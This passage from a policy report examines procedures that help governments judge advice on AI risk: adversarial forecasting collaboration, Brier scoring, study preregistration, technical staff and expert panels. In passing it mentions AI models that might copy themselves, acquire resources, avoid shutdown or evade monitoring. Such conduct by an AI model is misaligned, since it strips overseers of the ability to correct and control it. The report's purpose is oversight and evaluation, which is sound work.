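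Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, replied that experts may criticize bad work in their field whoever did it, and that the committee could not have covered the whole debate. Both points are reasonable, but a society that publishes a verdict on named people should at least hear from them first and examine both sides' main arguments. Doty found that nearly everyone he knew who had followed the technical debate judged the report according to their view of Safeguard, so the report settled very little. The society's general advice on how to present an analysis was better received, and GAO later cited it in a review of defence studies.

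### Bringing sceptics and worriers together

People who disagree can also investigate the disagreement together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They exchanged arguments and tried to identify events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds.

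The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group still thought a catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did. Misunderstanding was evidently not the main problem, because weeks of discussion would have cleared up much of it. The two groups also expected broadly similar things to happen by 2030. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer should narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

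The groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, which suggests that many sceptics doubt that the danger will come soon more than they doubt that it exists.

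The institute picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so their numbers don't show what experts in general believe. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The results can still help a minister, because they contradict any broker who says that all serious experts expect a catastrophe, or that none do. The minister can also use the list of questions to decide which evidence to look for.

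### Scoring forecasts

A government can check some forecasts by waiting for the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one.

In a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts on AI gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups scored very poorly on this question, the superforecasters about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84. Any forecaster can miss badly on one question, so an official should look at dozens of forecasts and check whether the errors mostly go in one direction.

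In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, would be 32 percent by the end of the year, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

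Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he isn't neutral. But he published his own mistake along with everyone else's, and others can check the revenue and test scores.

These results weaken one charge that critics made against brokers in 2023, that they exaggerated how fast AI would improve. Todd's review covers later forecasts, but the 2022 tournament had similar results, and a broker who told Congress in 2023 to expect rapid progress was closer to the truth than most forecasters. Two other charges need separate evidence. A broker who overstated what the models of 2023 could do was still wrong, even if later models could do it. And fast progress doesn't show that AI will cause a catastrophe, because a model can be very good at mathematics and remain under control.

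Scoring forecasts of catastrophe itself barely helps officials decide whom to trust. Suppose an official in 2023 trusted the institute's two groups equally, and that each group's risk was spread evenly over the years to 2100. After ten years without a catastrophe, the official should give 51 percent of their trust to the sceptics and 49 percent to the worried group. By 2100, still without one, the split would be only 56 to 44. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence but would come too late to be useful. Officials therefore have to score forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether models will evade monitoring or help novices in a laboratory. An adviser who predicts those steps well may still misjudge where they lead.

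### Registering studies and publishing null results

Medicine has the best evidence on how to stop researchers from hiding unwelcome results. Researchers register a trial before it starts, stating what they will measure and which outcome matters most. If they later drop the trial or emphasize a different outcome, others can tell.

Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) showed how much can go missing without such a check. They examined 74 antidepressant studies that companies had registered with the US drug regulator, which considered 38 of them (51 percent) positive. Of the studies published in journals, 94 percent appeared positive, because companies had left most of the other 36 unpublished or presented them as successes.

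Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Researchers began registering these trials publicly in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. The drop is so large that registration very likely contributed to it, though it may not explain all of it, since ordinary treatment had also improved, which made it harder for new drugs to show a benefit.

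An AI evaluator could record in advance which model it will test, how many times, and what result would count as dangerous. If publishing the plan would help a developer's competitors or criminals, the evaluator could deposit it with a government institute and release it later. The institute would then know how many studies to expect and could ask for any that were missing.

The plan should let evaluators report unplanned findings, as long as they label them as unplanned, because some of the most worrying behaviour in AI models is behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Registration can't improve a badly chosen test, such as a written exam meant to measure laboratory skill.

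### Staff who can question a broker

All these procedures produce documents that someone in the government must understand. When the Commerce Department drew on RAND's 2024 study of biological attacks, a well-trained official could have asked how many teams took part and how large an effect the study might have missed. RAND's full report showed that 12 teams took part and that the study might have missed a fairly large effect.

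During the Cold War, CIA staff did check the figures they were given. From 1955 to 1957, American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The CIA at first accepted the Air Force projections behind these estimates. Its analysts then studied Soviet aircraft factories, using photographs from spy planes and other technical evidence, and by 1958 they had shown that the estimates were far too high. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union never had more than 150 such bombers, plus about 50 used as refuelling tankers. The CIA did not need funding for bombers of its own, and its analysts could examine the evidence themselves instead of choosing between other people's conclusions.

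The analysts needed both the skill and the photographs. Similarly, a ministry that hires excellent engineers but cannot get test results from AI companies will still have to trust much of what a broker tells it.

A legislature that can't hire enough experts can bring them in temporarily. Doty proposed that congressional committees engage small, balanced panels of scientists for each two-year Congress. Each panel would help choose witnesses, question them at hearings, demand written answers and then write an assessment. Its members would stay out of the public debate on the subject. The Office of Technology Assessment used balanced panels to advise on its reports, but Doty's panels would also have questioned witnesses directly. On AI, such a panel could ask a company's scientist and a worried campaigner what evidence would change their minds, and notice if either avoided the question.

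### Which procedures have the best evidence

The procedures below are listed in order of the strength of their evidence, strongest first. The order is partly a judgment, because the evidence for registration comes from medicine and some of the other procedures have had only one or two well-documented trials.

| Procedure | What it counters best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Registering studies and publishing null results | Leaving out unwelcome results | Large differences in medicine, though not all of them due to registration |
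| Scoring forecasts | Errors that keep going in one direction | Clear records for short-term forecasts, almost none for catastrophes |
| Outside review with public replies | Overconfident claims and lost caveats | Reviewers catch some errors, but writers can ignore them |
| Technical staff in government | Vague answers and misleading summaries | A few good historical cases |
| Rival teams | Beliefs that a whole group of advisers shares | Useful on technical questions in 1976, poor on Soviet aims |
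| Structured disagreement | Claims that only one view is respectable | Small studies that clarified disagreements but hardly changed minds |
| Inquiry by a professional society | False or careless testimony | One well-known case, in which the inquiry was itself one-sided |

A procedure with a weak record can still be worth using. Structured disagreement, for example, is cheap to run and does little harm if it fails, whereas a society's inquiry can damage the reputations of innocent people. Technical staff deserve more money than their place in the table suggests, because a government would struggle to use the procedures listed above them without their help.

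None of these procedures can recover evidence that an AI company refuses to share. Outside reviewers of METR's report on Anthropic could check its arithmetic and reasoning, but not the passages that Anthropic removed. Registration would at least show that a test had taken place, so an official could ask the company for the result.
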